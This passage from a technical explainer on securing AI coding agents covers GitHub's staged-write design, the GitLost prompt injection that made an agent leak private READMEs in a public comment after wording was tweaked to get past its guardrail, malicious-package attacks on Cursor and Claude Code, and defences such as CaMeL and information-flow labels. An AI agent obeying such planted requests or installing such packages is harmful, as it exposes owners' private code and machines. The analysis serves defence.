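By default, the agent can read the repository where the workflow runs and all public repositories. The workflow's author must supply an additional token to let it read any other private repository. A setting can restrict the agent to certain repositories, but without it, the agent can access everything the token allows.

The gateway can also filter content by author. GitHub ranks merged code as most trusted, followed by posts from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, then posts from outside contributors, and finally everyone else's. In public repositories, the gateway by default keeps only the top two levels and removes everything else from the results of the agent's GitHub tools before the model sees them.

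This filter is much harder to fool than one that looks for suspicious wording, because an attacker can rephrase a post but can't easily become a collaborator. Like the filter in Meta's example, it would also remove the calendar bug report. The workflow's author can define a label that a maintainer adds to let an issue through. The agent then has to wait for a person to read the report, and that person may overlook a planted instruction.

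### How a staged write works

In the standard design, the agent never has permission to change anything on GitHub. It can only make a staged write, a proposed change that separate software checks and applies later:

1. The agent calls a tool for one kind of write, such as adding a comment. A small server checks the format of the request and adds it to a file.
2. The agent finishes, and GitHub stores the file.
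3. A second model reads the proposed writes and any patch. It looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy, and has no permission to write to GitHub itself.
4. If the second model finds nothing, a new job starts. This job has permission to write, but only for the kinds of write that the workflow uses.
5. The job runs a fixed series of checks and sends whatever passes to GitHub.

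The fixed checks cover the type, number, content and destination of the agent's writes. The workflow's author decides which types to allow, so an agent that sorts issues might be allowed to add labels but not to open pull requests. The author also sets a maximum for each type. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), if the limit is three pull requests and the agent proposes four, the software rejects all four.

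The content rules clean the text and remove links to sites that are not on an approved list, since such links could lead readers to a malicious site or leak private data. Other rules look for passwords and tokens. GitHub rates its search for credential-like patterns as only moderately effective because it can miss credentials in a new or disguised format.

A comment normally goes to the issue or pull request that started the run, unless the author lets the agent choose another. The agent can write to a different repository only if that repository's exact name is on a list. If there is no list, the software blocks writes to any other repository.

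All these rules are hard blocks. Apart from the first check on format, the agent gets no result until it has stopped, so it can't adjust a rejected comment and try again in the same run. It could do so with an approval classifier that returns decisions while the agent is still working. An attacker could still file another issue and start a new run.

Whether the second model, the detector, can stop a write depends on a setting. *Security Architecture* requires a "safe" verdict before any write goes ahead, but the software also has a warning mode, which GitHub's own developers were using in July 2026. In the discussion of *feat* (2026), a change to GitHub's Agentic Workflows code, an automatic message reports that the detector had produced no result and that the workflow had opened a pull request anyway, with a warning that a person must review it. A company that relies on the detector should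 check which mode is on.

#### Weak points around the checks

Trusted software sometimes has to handle files that the agent controls. To turn the agent's edits into a commit, a program with a token runs Git in a folder where the agent could write. The specification describes how a hijacked agent could leave misleading Git settings there, so that the program uses the wrong repository or runs something it shouldn't. GitHub's software therefore looks first at a list of repositories fixed in advance, and reads the settings without running any program they name. According to the specification, the software can still be misled in some ways. The sandbox escapes that Fadilpašić reported had the same underlying cause.

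Workflows can also keep notes from one run to the next. An instruction planted in a stranger's text could get around the filter on authors if a run that had read the text could write notes for a run that trusts only maintainers. To prevent this, GitHub stores the notes separately for each trust level. A less trusted run can read notes from a more trusted one, but not the reverse.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections in GitHub Agentic Workflows do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs that a team adds. Using GitHub Agentic Workflows therefore does not guarantee that an agent can make only staged writes.

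### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, less than a month after the public preview began, the security company Noma Security published a successful attack that it called GitLost. Levi, in *GitLost*, lists the settings of the workflow that Noma attacked:

- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- It read the issue's title and body.
- It could post a comment in reply.
- It could read the organisation's other repositories, both public and private.

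An attacker needed only a public repository where anyone could open an issue, and did not need an account in the organisation or any programming skill. Noma's issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from a public repository and a private one, and posted their contents in a public comment.

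GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying variations until a small change in wording led the model to comply instead of refusing. Levi attributes this to a failure of the model's judgement, which makes the guardrail a soft block. GitHub's hard blocks all worked as designed but did not stop the leak.

| Control | Why it did not stop GitLost |
|---|---|
| Isolated container | The agent had no need to escape |
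| Credentials outside the container | The agent could use the token without seeing it |
| Firewall | The text left through GitHub, not through a forbidden server |
| No permission to write | The agent only had to read, and to propose a comment |
| Limits on type and number | The workflow allowed comments, and one was enough |
| Limit on destination | The comment belonged on the attacker's own issue, which was public |
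| Content rules | An ordinary README contains no password to detect |

According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access to a repository can normally start a workflow. That default did not help in GitLost, where an automation started the run by assigning the stranger's issue.

The other default is the author filter, which removes posts from the results of the agent's GitHub tools. Levi's list of settings does not mention this filter, and it might have missed the issue anyway, because the text of the issue that starts a workflow can reach the agent separately, through a step that cleans up its formatting. That step neutralises things like web code and unapproved links but leaves a polite request in plain English unchanged.

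#### The workflow or the architecture?

The workflow's configuration clearly contributed to the leak. With the default token, the agent could not have read a second private repository, so somebody must have given it broader access. *Security Architecture* says its layers can't correct overly permissive settings. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also describes the agent as misconfigured in its headline.

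But GitHub also knew that the architecture had a gap here. Before Noma published, GitHub Next, the research group that developed the system, conceded in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter on authors "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The group's software already used information-flow control to label data from private repositories and track where it went. It could in principle have recognised that private data was heading for a public page, but it did not yet block anything on that basis.

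Other defaults widened the gap. If an author supplied a broad token and did not set a list of repositories, the agent could access everything the token covered. According to GitHub, when the author set the list to "all" or "public", the gateway's guard on other tools accepted every write.

Earlier GitHub documentation describes an automatic lockdown for workflows in public repositories that was supposed to prevent the token from accessing private repositories. Noma's agent read a private repository anyway, so the lockdown either was not in force or did not work.

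The calendar developer has a good reason to set up the workflow this way, since the agent must read the paid product and answer a stranger in public. GitHub also documents reading across repositories as a feature. Calling the workflow "misconfigured" is therefore unfair. The configuration made the leak possible, but the architecture had no rule to make this access safe for a team that needed it.

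InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who argues that a private repository was never a security boundary and only seemed to be one while every reader was a human employee. That goes a little too far, because the boundary still kept outsiders from opening the repository themselves. The data leaked because the agent could open the repository and would take requests from outsiders.

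#### GitHub's response

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub knew Noma was going to publish but had not answered questions from The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. Forkast later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. GitHub issued no security advisory and no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many companies rely on that catalogue to learn about flaws, so a team with such a workflow could easily have missed the news.

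Software can prevent the leak by refusing to publish anything from a run that has read private data, without having to interpret the request. The Next Web also reported Noma's view that the flaw can't be fixed in code, but this is true only of the prompt injection.

GitHub now has a guard of this kind, which protects against moving data from private to public places. A code change on 12 July, six days after Noma's post, lets a workflow's author opt out of it. The guard was already in the gateway's specification by then, and the description of the change doesn't mention GitLost, so it's unclear whether Noma's attack prompted the guard.

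By October the specification listed private-to-public exposure as a separate threat. The guard is on by default, and an author has to opt out explicitly. Strict mode, which *Under the hood* describes as the default, rejected a complete opt-out in July but still let an author exempt particular MCP servers. Under the October specification, it rejects both. Outside strict mode, an author who opts out gets a warning.

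The guard should stop a workflow configured like Noma's, because its decision depends on the data's source and destination, not on how an attacker words the request. It would also stop the calendar agent from doing its whole job in one run. The company could leave out the private tests, as with Copilot. The company could also turn off strict mode and opt out, but that would restore the conditions for GitLost.

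Or it could split the work between an agent that writes the fix without access to any private code and a separate job that runs the paid product's tests and returns only "pass" or "fail". Each result carries one bit of information, so even a hijacked test job would need at least eight runs to leak one eight-bit character. But the agent would not see the error messages, which programmers often need to correct a failed fix. The job's logs would also have to stay private because, according to the specification, diagnostic messages can carry private data into a public log.

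### What staged writes cannot judge

According to GitHub's specification, a fooled agent that stays within its limits may still get content past the checks that looks legitimate but is wrong for the situation. The specification addresses this risk with monitoring, detection of unusual activity and periodic review. All of these can come too late for a leak, because GitHub emails new comments to people who follow an issue, and deleting the comment does not recall the emails.

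The content rules match certain forms of text, such as links or strings that look like tokens, but secret information often has no special form. If the agent explains in its own words how the paid product schedules recurring events, the explanation looks like any other helpful comment. Even a check for copied code would miss it, because nothing in it is copied.

Limits on how many comments an agent can post are just as easy to overestimate. They work well against spam, where the harm grows with each comment, but a leak may need only one comment, which can hold a long source file.

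An agent can post a harmful reply without any attacker being involved. For example, it might truthfully tell the person who reported a bug that the company's paid product has the same bug, which nobody has fixed there yet. The comment is polite, accurate and relevant to the issue, but the company might not want strangers to know. Software could block it only if it could identify what the company regards as confidential, which may not be written down anywhere. Similarly, the checks can confirm that the agent was allowed to propose a patch, but not that the patch is safe to merge.

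A person could make these judgements, and staged writes make that more practical. A developer who reviews one comment and one pull request at the end of a run makes far fewer decisions than one who answers dozens of permission prompts. GitHub's software has a preview mode that shows the proposed writes without carrying them out. But the reviewer needs to know which sentences draw on private code, and can't tell that from the text of a comment.

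## Designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

A record of where an agent got its information would help whoever reviews its comments. Some research systems keep such a record for all the data an agent handles. Others divide the work so that the model choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. Both approaches are meant to limit the harm when planted instructions fool a model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that harms the system or its environment. This includes harm through the agent's output, such as a link that carries private data. The Rule of Two limits which powers a session may combine, whereas this principle would let an agent keep all of them as long as untrusted text can't control their use.

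### Six patterns

The paper describes six ways to build an agent that follows the principle. Three of them can handle jobs with several steps.

In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness blocks any call that isn't on the list. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email one named address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can still change what the email says, because that text comes from the calendar.

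This pattern suits tasks with predictable steps better than debugging. An agent fixing the midnight bug learns only partway through that it needs a newer time-zone package, so a list of actions fixed at the start would not include installing it. The list could include general permission to run commands, but then a planted instruction could influence which commands the agent runs.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the agent in two:

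1. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls. It never sees untrusted content.
2. When the job involves such content, the privileged model passes it to a quarantined model, which can process text but has no tools.
3. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, and shows the privileged model only the name.
4. The privileged model can use the name in a later call, for example to send a message to the address stored under it. The software fills in the real address when the call runs.

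A planted instruction can fool the quarantined model, but that model can't act. The privileged model can act, but the instruction never reaches it.

Code-then-execute goes further by having the privileged model write a complete program that calls tools, passes untrusted text to quarantined models and handles the results. Software then runs the program. Unlike a fixed list, a program can contain conditions and loops, so it can respond to what it finds, but only in ways the model wrote into it beforehand.

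The other patterns are narrower. An action selector picks from predefined actions and never receives their results. Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model, which is allowed to return only something like a yes or a no. Context minimisation removes text that is no longer needed, such as a customer's original message, before the model writes its answer.

### The software-engineering case study

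Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, including a coding assistant that reads online documentation, installs packages and pushes commits. They assume that a web page or outside code may hijack this assistant, and they compare three designs for it.

In the basic design, the user must confirm sensitive actions, such as downloading a package or pushing a commit. This removes much of the automation that made the agent attractive. The protection is also weaker than it seems, because a hijacked agent can put the harmful action in the code it writes instead of performing it. The user then approves an ordinary-looking edit and triggers the harm later by running the program.

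The second design lets the agent use only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. Its security depends on how well those sources and tools were chosen. According to the paper, this restriction significantly limits the agent's usefulness. For the calendar job, it would rule out the personal blog that explains the file format.

The safest design uses a quarantined model to read outside documentation and code and convert them into a description of an interface, meaning a list of the functions that a package offers and the inputs they take. The description follows a strict format, which might limit function names to 30 characters, for example. The coding model sees only this description, so a planted instruction would have to survive the conversion to reach it, which the paper describes as unlikely. The drawback is that the coding model gets no explanations or examples.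 The description could include the time-zone package's function for converting dates, but not the warning that the function behaves differently at midnight.

Even this design reduces the risk of injection but doesn't eliminate it, because 30 characters can hold a few words. It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the danger comes from the reference material. With the calendar bug, though, the stranger's issue is a large part of the request.

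The paper concludes that agents meant to solve arbitrary tasks are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees as long as they and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. It recommends building agents for particular applications, with clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and combining several patterns. A coding agent that can run any command is close to general-purpose, and the paper lists only the dual-model pattern, out of the six, as applicable to it.

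### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the dual-model and code-then-execute patterns. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text.

Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Suppose the program looks up a colleague's address in a document and then sends that colleague a file. Planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the file there while still following its plan.

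CaMeL therefore attaches two kinds of label to each value (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). One records the value's sources, and the other records who may read it. Before each tool call, the software that runs the program passes the labels to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user. Another might block an email containing private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data.

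### The label rule

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s. Its central rule is that a result carries the combined labels of everything that influenced it. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, set out a version with two labels:

- The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. A result is trusted only if all of its inputs are.
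- The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If a result depends on inputs x and y, then readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), the people who may read both.

For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

An action runs only if the labels permit it. The integrity policy allows an action if everything that influenced the decision, including the action's details, is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave if every recipient is in the data's set of permitted readers. A system can require an action to satisfy both policies or either one. If either is enough, an agent can send private data to people outside that set, provided that no untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

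Like GitHub's guard against private-to-public leaks, the rule doesn't depend on how an attacker words the text. But nobody can trace which words in a model's context produced which words in its answer, so the rule must cautiously apply the labels of everything the model has read to everything it writes. A system like this could warn a reviewer that a comment may draw on private code, but it couldn't identify which sentence does.

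Someone also has to assign the first labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents Microsoft's FIDES system, had to add labels to its test data because the benchmark had none. Labeling is difficult on GitHub because one site holds material from many sources. FLOWSH, built by Kim and colleagues, gives a single label to everything a command downloads from the same web host, so it treats a colleague's code and a stranger's as equally trustworthy.

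### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, whose four groups of tasks involve office work, Slack, banking and travel. None involves coding, so these results can't show how well CaMeL would work in a repository.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Twin Agent*. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero, but it also halved the share of tasks completed, from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computing costs, the team gave CaMeL three attempts at each plan instead of the usual ten. *Twin Agent* puts the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%, so the extra attempts would not have closed the gap.

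Some of the loss comes from policies that block harmless work. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, it completed 49 and blocked at least 17. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks.

The rest comes largely from having to plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most failures in their tests had this cause. An ordinary agent can add a step after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. The program also has to be written for the format of a tool's output before the tool runs, so the team had to add those formats to the tools' descriptions.

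More capable models seem to plan better under these limits. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran with CaMeL's policies off, so they measured only the drop caused by planning ahead. The drop could be larger for debugging, where a programmer often runs a test because the next step depends on the result.

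### Leaks and extensions

CaMeL protects data only if its labels are right, and Garby and colleagues found two ways in which secrets can escape them.

CaMeL can leak secret information when part of a program doesn't run. Suppose a program changes a public value only if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the value labelled as public. But anyone who sees the unchanged value can infer that the condition was false. Computer scientists described this kind of leak decades before language models existed.

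The second leak comes from CaMeL's retries after failures. If a secret determines whether a policy blocks an attempt, the outcome reveals one bit of that secret. One bit may not matter, but the retry loop is outside the software that tracks labels, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret bit by bit. Removing the retries would close this leak but make CaMeL less useful, since Hu and colleagues attribute the drop from about 35% to 30.9% to allowing fewer retries.

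Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every operation passes labels on. They proved that it restricts information flow correctly even in programs that a model writes while the agent is running, and a computer checked the proofs. The proofs don't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built in LLMbda was about as useful as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proofs don't rule out such attacks because they cover only how labels spread, and a policy can still permit something harmful.

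Another weakness appears when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the job and a third sent messages. All of them ran CaMeL. The coordinator safely received a planted instruction from the database as untrusted data, but then included that data in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and sent private information to an outsider. The same could happen in software work if a coordinator pasted a web-search agent's summary into the instructions for an agent that edits code.

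Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent can use the data, but its privileged model never reads it.

| Defence | Average attack success rate across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These average rates come from a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model for each defence. Results varied widely between models. Without a defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The team warns that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones. Multi-CaMeL still has the first leak that Garby and colleagues described, and untrusted data can still determine which of the planned paths the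 program takes.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of possible steps and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends the model a description of that path, and the model can write a new plan. CaMeL detects a violation only when it reaches the forbidden call, and it may have wasted a lot of work by then.

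This approach can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a drastic step. A company could use it to forbid any public message after a step that opens a private repository. In the paper's comparison, CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in advance. The rest depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeLoT supplements CaMeL's own checks. CaMeLoT also needs a complete program to examine, and an agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result doesn't have one.

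### Labels in the calendar job

The following table applies the label rule to the calendar job, assuming the developer's request contains nothing confidential. Each row shows the label of the agent's whole context after that step.

| Step | Integrity | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the developer's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Read the stranger's issue | Untrusted | Everyone |
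| Read web pages and install the package | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Run the paid product's tests | Untrusted | The company |
| Write the final patch and the reply | Untrusted | The company |

The context becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads the stranger's issue, and it stays untrusted for the rest of the job. The agent's plan depends on the stranger's account of the bug, the patch depends on the plan, and the reply describes the patch, so all three are labelled untrusted too. The labels are correct because the issue influenced all three, as the stranger intended.

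Opening the pull request violates both policies. An untrusted source influenced the decision, and anyone could read the pull request, although the label allows only the company to read the result. The system must either block the job or ask someone to approve it.

The company could relax the integrity policy for pull requests, because anyone may propose a change to a public library. The pull request would still violate the confidentiality policy, because the agent has seen the paid product's code. If the agent wrote the patch before running the private tests, the patch would stay public. But if a test failed and the agent revised the patch, the new version would carry the company's label.

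Running the tests separately and telling the coding agent only whether they passed reduces the leak to one bit. Under the strict rule, even that bit counts as company data, so someone has to approve its release. FIDES has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, but its evaluation didn't use it. Garby and colleagues object that when such a value gets through, nobody can tell from the run whether it was a harmless result or a leak.

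LLMbda has an explicit operation, called endorsement, that marks untrusted data as trusted and leaves a record others can inspect. A maintainer could endorse the issue before the agent starts, which would mean reading a few paragraphs, but the web pages and the package would still be untrusted. Or the maintainer could endorse the finished patch, which amounts to reviewing the code. In either case, a person or something else the company trusts has to make a judgement that can't be derived from the labels.

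Endorsing a GitHub issue as trustworthy shouldn't also permit the agent to release private code. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement in LLMbda can change the integrity label and leave the confidentiality guarantee intact. A company would lose the benefit of that separation if its system allowed any action that satisfied either the integrity policy or the confidentiality policy, because once all the inputs counted as trusted, the agent could send private code to anyone.

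### Tests on real bug reports

Nobody appears to have published a test of CaMeL itself on repository work, but two teams have tested related designs on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues from well-known open-source projects.

Hu and colleagues selected 232 bug reports and added an instruction to each, telling the agent to write specific text to a new file or delete an existing file. All the agents used GPT-5.2.

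| Design | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, with hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |

In the strict design, the privileged model could edit the code but received nothing from the model that had read the issue. It fixed no bugs because it wasn't told what was wrong. Most people would deploy a less strict version of the dual-model pattern, but giving the privileged model stored values it can't read wouldn't have helped much. Such values are enough for a task like forwarding an email address, but fixing a bug requires information about what the bug is.

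Twin Agent lets a little information through. An Explore Agent reads the issue and follows the work of a Safe Agent, which makes the edits. At each step, the Explore Agent can send a short hint about what to do next. The Safe Agent already has the code and its own progress in context, so the hint only needs to supply the missing detail. For the calendar bug, the hint could be that events are split at midnight before the time zone is applied. A separate check by a language model blocks hints that look like attacks.

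The design relies on its messages being too short to hijack a recent model. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising malicious hints against the Safe Agent and its detector, then planting text in the issue to make the Explore Agent forward them. When tested alone, the Explore Agent copied the hints every time. In complete runs, the attack succeeded on 11 of the 232 bug reports, or 4.7%. None of those 11 attacks worked again when the team repeated each run five times, so the successes seem to have depended partly on chance. On a public repository, however, an attacker can try again by filing another issue.

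Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but made attacks more likely to succeed. The 100-character version cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee. The length limit is strictly enforced, but a short hint may still fool the Safe Agent, depending on the models.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow no free text at all. A quarantined agent reads the bug report, investigates a copy of the repository and fills in a form. The form can contain only numbers and choices from fixed lists:

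- the category of the bug and the expected size of the fix
- the suspicious files, each identified by its number in a list of the repository's files
- the first and last lines of each suspicious passage, and its likely role in the bug

A planner that has never seen the report uses the form to write three possible plans. A quarantined judge compares them with the report and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then makes the fix in a clean copy of the repository, using the form and the chosen plan.

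On 180 bug reports, none of the attacks made this agent create the extra file specified in the planted text. The design explains this result, since a line number can't contain an instruction. But a hijacked quarantined agent can still choose which lines the privileged agent suspects. A false report could point it to a working security check and classify the check as a bug. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information because these don't replace its task, but that distinction may matter less to a company that publishes the resulting patch.

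The form also leaves out information that some fixes need. It can record that the calendar library mishandles dates in a certain function, but not which day the reporter expected to see, so the planner has to guess the expected day from the code.

Both teams treat the repository as trusted. In Twin Agent, the output of each command goes to the Safe Agent as well as the Explore Agent. If the calendar agent installed a malicious time-zone package and ran the tests, text the package printed would reach the Safe Agent, which has permission to edit, without passing through the hint limit or the detector.

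### Labels for a command line

FLOWSH addresses the command line, which is harder to control than a tool with one clear purpose. The text of a command doesn't show everything it will do, so FLOWSH records which files the command opens and which sites it contacts as it runs, and adds their labels to those of the agent's context. It checks each network request before sending it. Changes to files go into a temporary layer, and FLOWSH applies them only if the labels permit it or a person approves. The labels stay attached to the files, so an untrusted download remains untrusted in later sessions.

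Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks in a simulated workplace, with mock versions of GitHub, email and other services. Some tasks involved fixing a GitHub issue or implementing a feature and opening a pull request. The team also ran 19 attacks, assuming that the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote once planted text reached it. The text reached the model in 40 runs, and no attack succeeded in any of them, even with nobody available to approve or deny actions. Because the test gave the model no chance to resist, the result shows what the labels and the sandbox can block without the model's help.

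The cost depended on what the task combined. Each task in the table ran three times, with an idealised approver that allowed every harmless action and denied every malicious one.

| Data the task needs | Completed with an approver | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

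The calendar job belongs in the last row. Without an approver, FLOWSH completed 22% of those runs, mostly because it blocked a network request or a tool call that the task required. With the ideal approver it completed 78%, but real approvers are much worse, as Anthropic's study of professional testers found. Across all the office and programming tasks, FLOWSH made 1.2 approval requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that requested approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions when they get fewer requests, with an explanation of where the data came from.

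FLOWSH did better on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 than on the office tasks. Without an approver, it completed 61.8% of runs, compared with 77.9% for the permissive sandbox. But these tasks started with files that the researchers had labelled trusted and public, so they seldom created the conflict that blocked the office tasks. Some of the gap with the sandbox was unrelated to labels. FLOWSH stops every program when the command that started it ends, so it can't support tasks that need a background server.

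The 19 attacks tried to send out private data or change protected files, such as scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves work. None tried to plant a weakness in the project's own code, which the labels wouldn't have prevented. FLOWSH's policy lets an agent that has read untrusted text edit ordinary files in its working directory, because otherwise the agent couldn't fix a bug reported by a stranger. In the Terminal-Bench tests, FLOWSH also treated package registries as trusted. With that setting, an agent that had read nothing untrusted could install a malicious package, and FLOWSH would label the package's files as trusted.

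## Malicious packages and harmful patches

A coding agent installs programs written by strangers. It also writes code that other people will run outside the agent's sandbox, with whatever permissions each machine's owner gives it.

### Installing a package runs its code

Besides copying a package's files, many package managers run a set-up script that comes with it. The script may have a good purpose, such as compiling code for a particular computer, and it runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation. Developers can often turn these scripts off, but the package's code still runs when the tests load it.

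NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* (August 2025) shows how a malicious package can get past a guardrail that only looks for dangerous requests. The researchers tested Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When a GitHub issue told the agent to download and run a program, Cursor warned the user and refused. The researchers then put the harmful code in a package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project's dependencies, the outside code the project relies on. When a user asked the agent to review open pull requests, it installed the dependencies to test the change, and the harmful code ran.

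The second attempt looked routine, because programmers install dependencies whenever they test a change. The agent trusted the package because it was listed in a pull request, which nobody had reviewed yet. Willison's objection to approval classifiers was about this kind of package. NVIDIA advises developers to "assume prompt injection" and to keep fully autonomous agents in a separate virtual machine, with limited access to the network and company data.

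The harmful code doesn't have to be in the repository. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. Claude Code followed the project's set-up notes, hit an ordinary error and ran the command suggested in the error message. That command fetched harmful code from elsewhere and ran it with the developer's permissions. A careful reader might have noticed that the set-up script ran something it had downloaded, but many legitimate installers do that too.

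Claude Code had trusted the project's own instructions. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show everything a set-up command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This would help, provided that the agent then runs the exact copy it showed, because the contents may have changed if it downloads the file again.

An agent can also install the wrong package when nobody has planted an instruction. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors, looking at files published to help AI agents use the companies' documentation. On 120 sites, such a file pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered.

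The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted it within an hour, and a few dozen more machines followed. The agents responsible included Claude, Codex and Hermes. The instructions came from the real vendor, so checking their source would not have helped.

### Plugin4Shell

Developers often guard against unexpected changes by pinning a dependency, or fixing it to one exact version. Plug-in marketplaces for coding agents do the same. After someone reviews a version of a plug-in, the marketplace records its commit hash, which identifies that exact snapshot of the code. Every later installation should then deliver the reviewed code.

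On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, all four agents requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plug-in's repository could substitute different code without the user clicking on anything, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The mistake was in the harness, so even a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the substitution.

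The fix is one line of code, according to Constantin's (2026) article for The Next Web, also titled *Plugin4Shell*. After fetching the plug-in, the agent checks the version on disk and stops if it differs from the pinned one. Anthropic added the fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

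AIR sells a plug-in marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in its main finding, but the two patches support that finding. AIR also points out that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the check has to happen inside the agent. A company that had reviewed and pinned every plug-in was still exposed until it updated the agent.

### Dependency policies

A dependency policy states which packages an agent may install and where it may get them. A strict policy might pin package versions and limit the agent to a private registry that holds only packages someone at the company has approved. The agent in NVIDIA's test could have installed the harmful package under such a policy only if someone had approved it.

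Pinning a package keeps its code the same, which is useful only if the code was safe to begin with. It also blocks updates, which the calendar company needs because time-zone packages go out of date whenever a government changes its time-zone rules. Each update needs another approval, and a developer who checks only that the package has a familiar name adds little protection.

Agents make approval harder by choosing dependencies themselves. Tencent (2026) calls the resulting risk "ghost dependencies" and warns that attackers could study which packages a particular model tends to pick, then exploit known flaws in them or plant malicious versions. To address this, Tencent has published a plug-in for its own coding tool that runs a check before the agent's command is executed.

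Pinning a plug-in to a reviewed version may also leave some risks in place. Red Hat (2026) notes that a plug-in can register a remote MCP server, whose owner can change the server's responses without changing any code the company reviewed. A plug-in's skill files, which contain instructions for the model, can carry a prompt injection from a source the user already trusts. Red Hat knows of no automated defence against this kind of injection.

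Offline builds, as in Codex cloud, go further by disconnecting the agent once the approved packages are in place. This would have stopped the 0DIN demonstration, which had to fetch its harmful code during set-up. It would not stop a package that already contained harmful code, but that code could not send out any data it stole.

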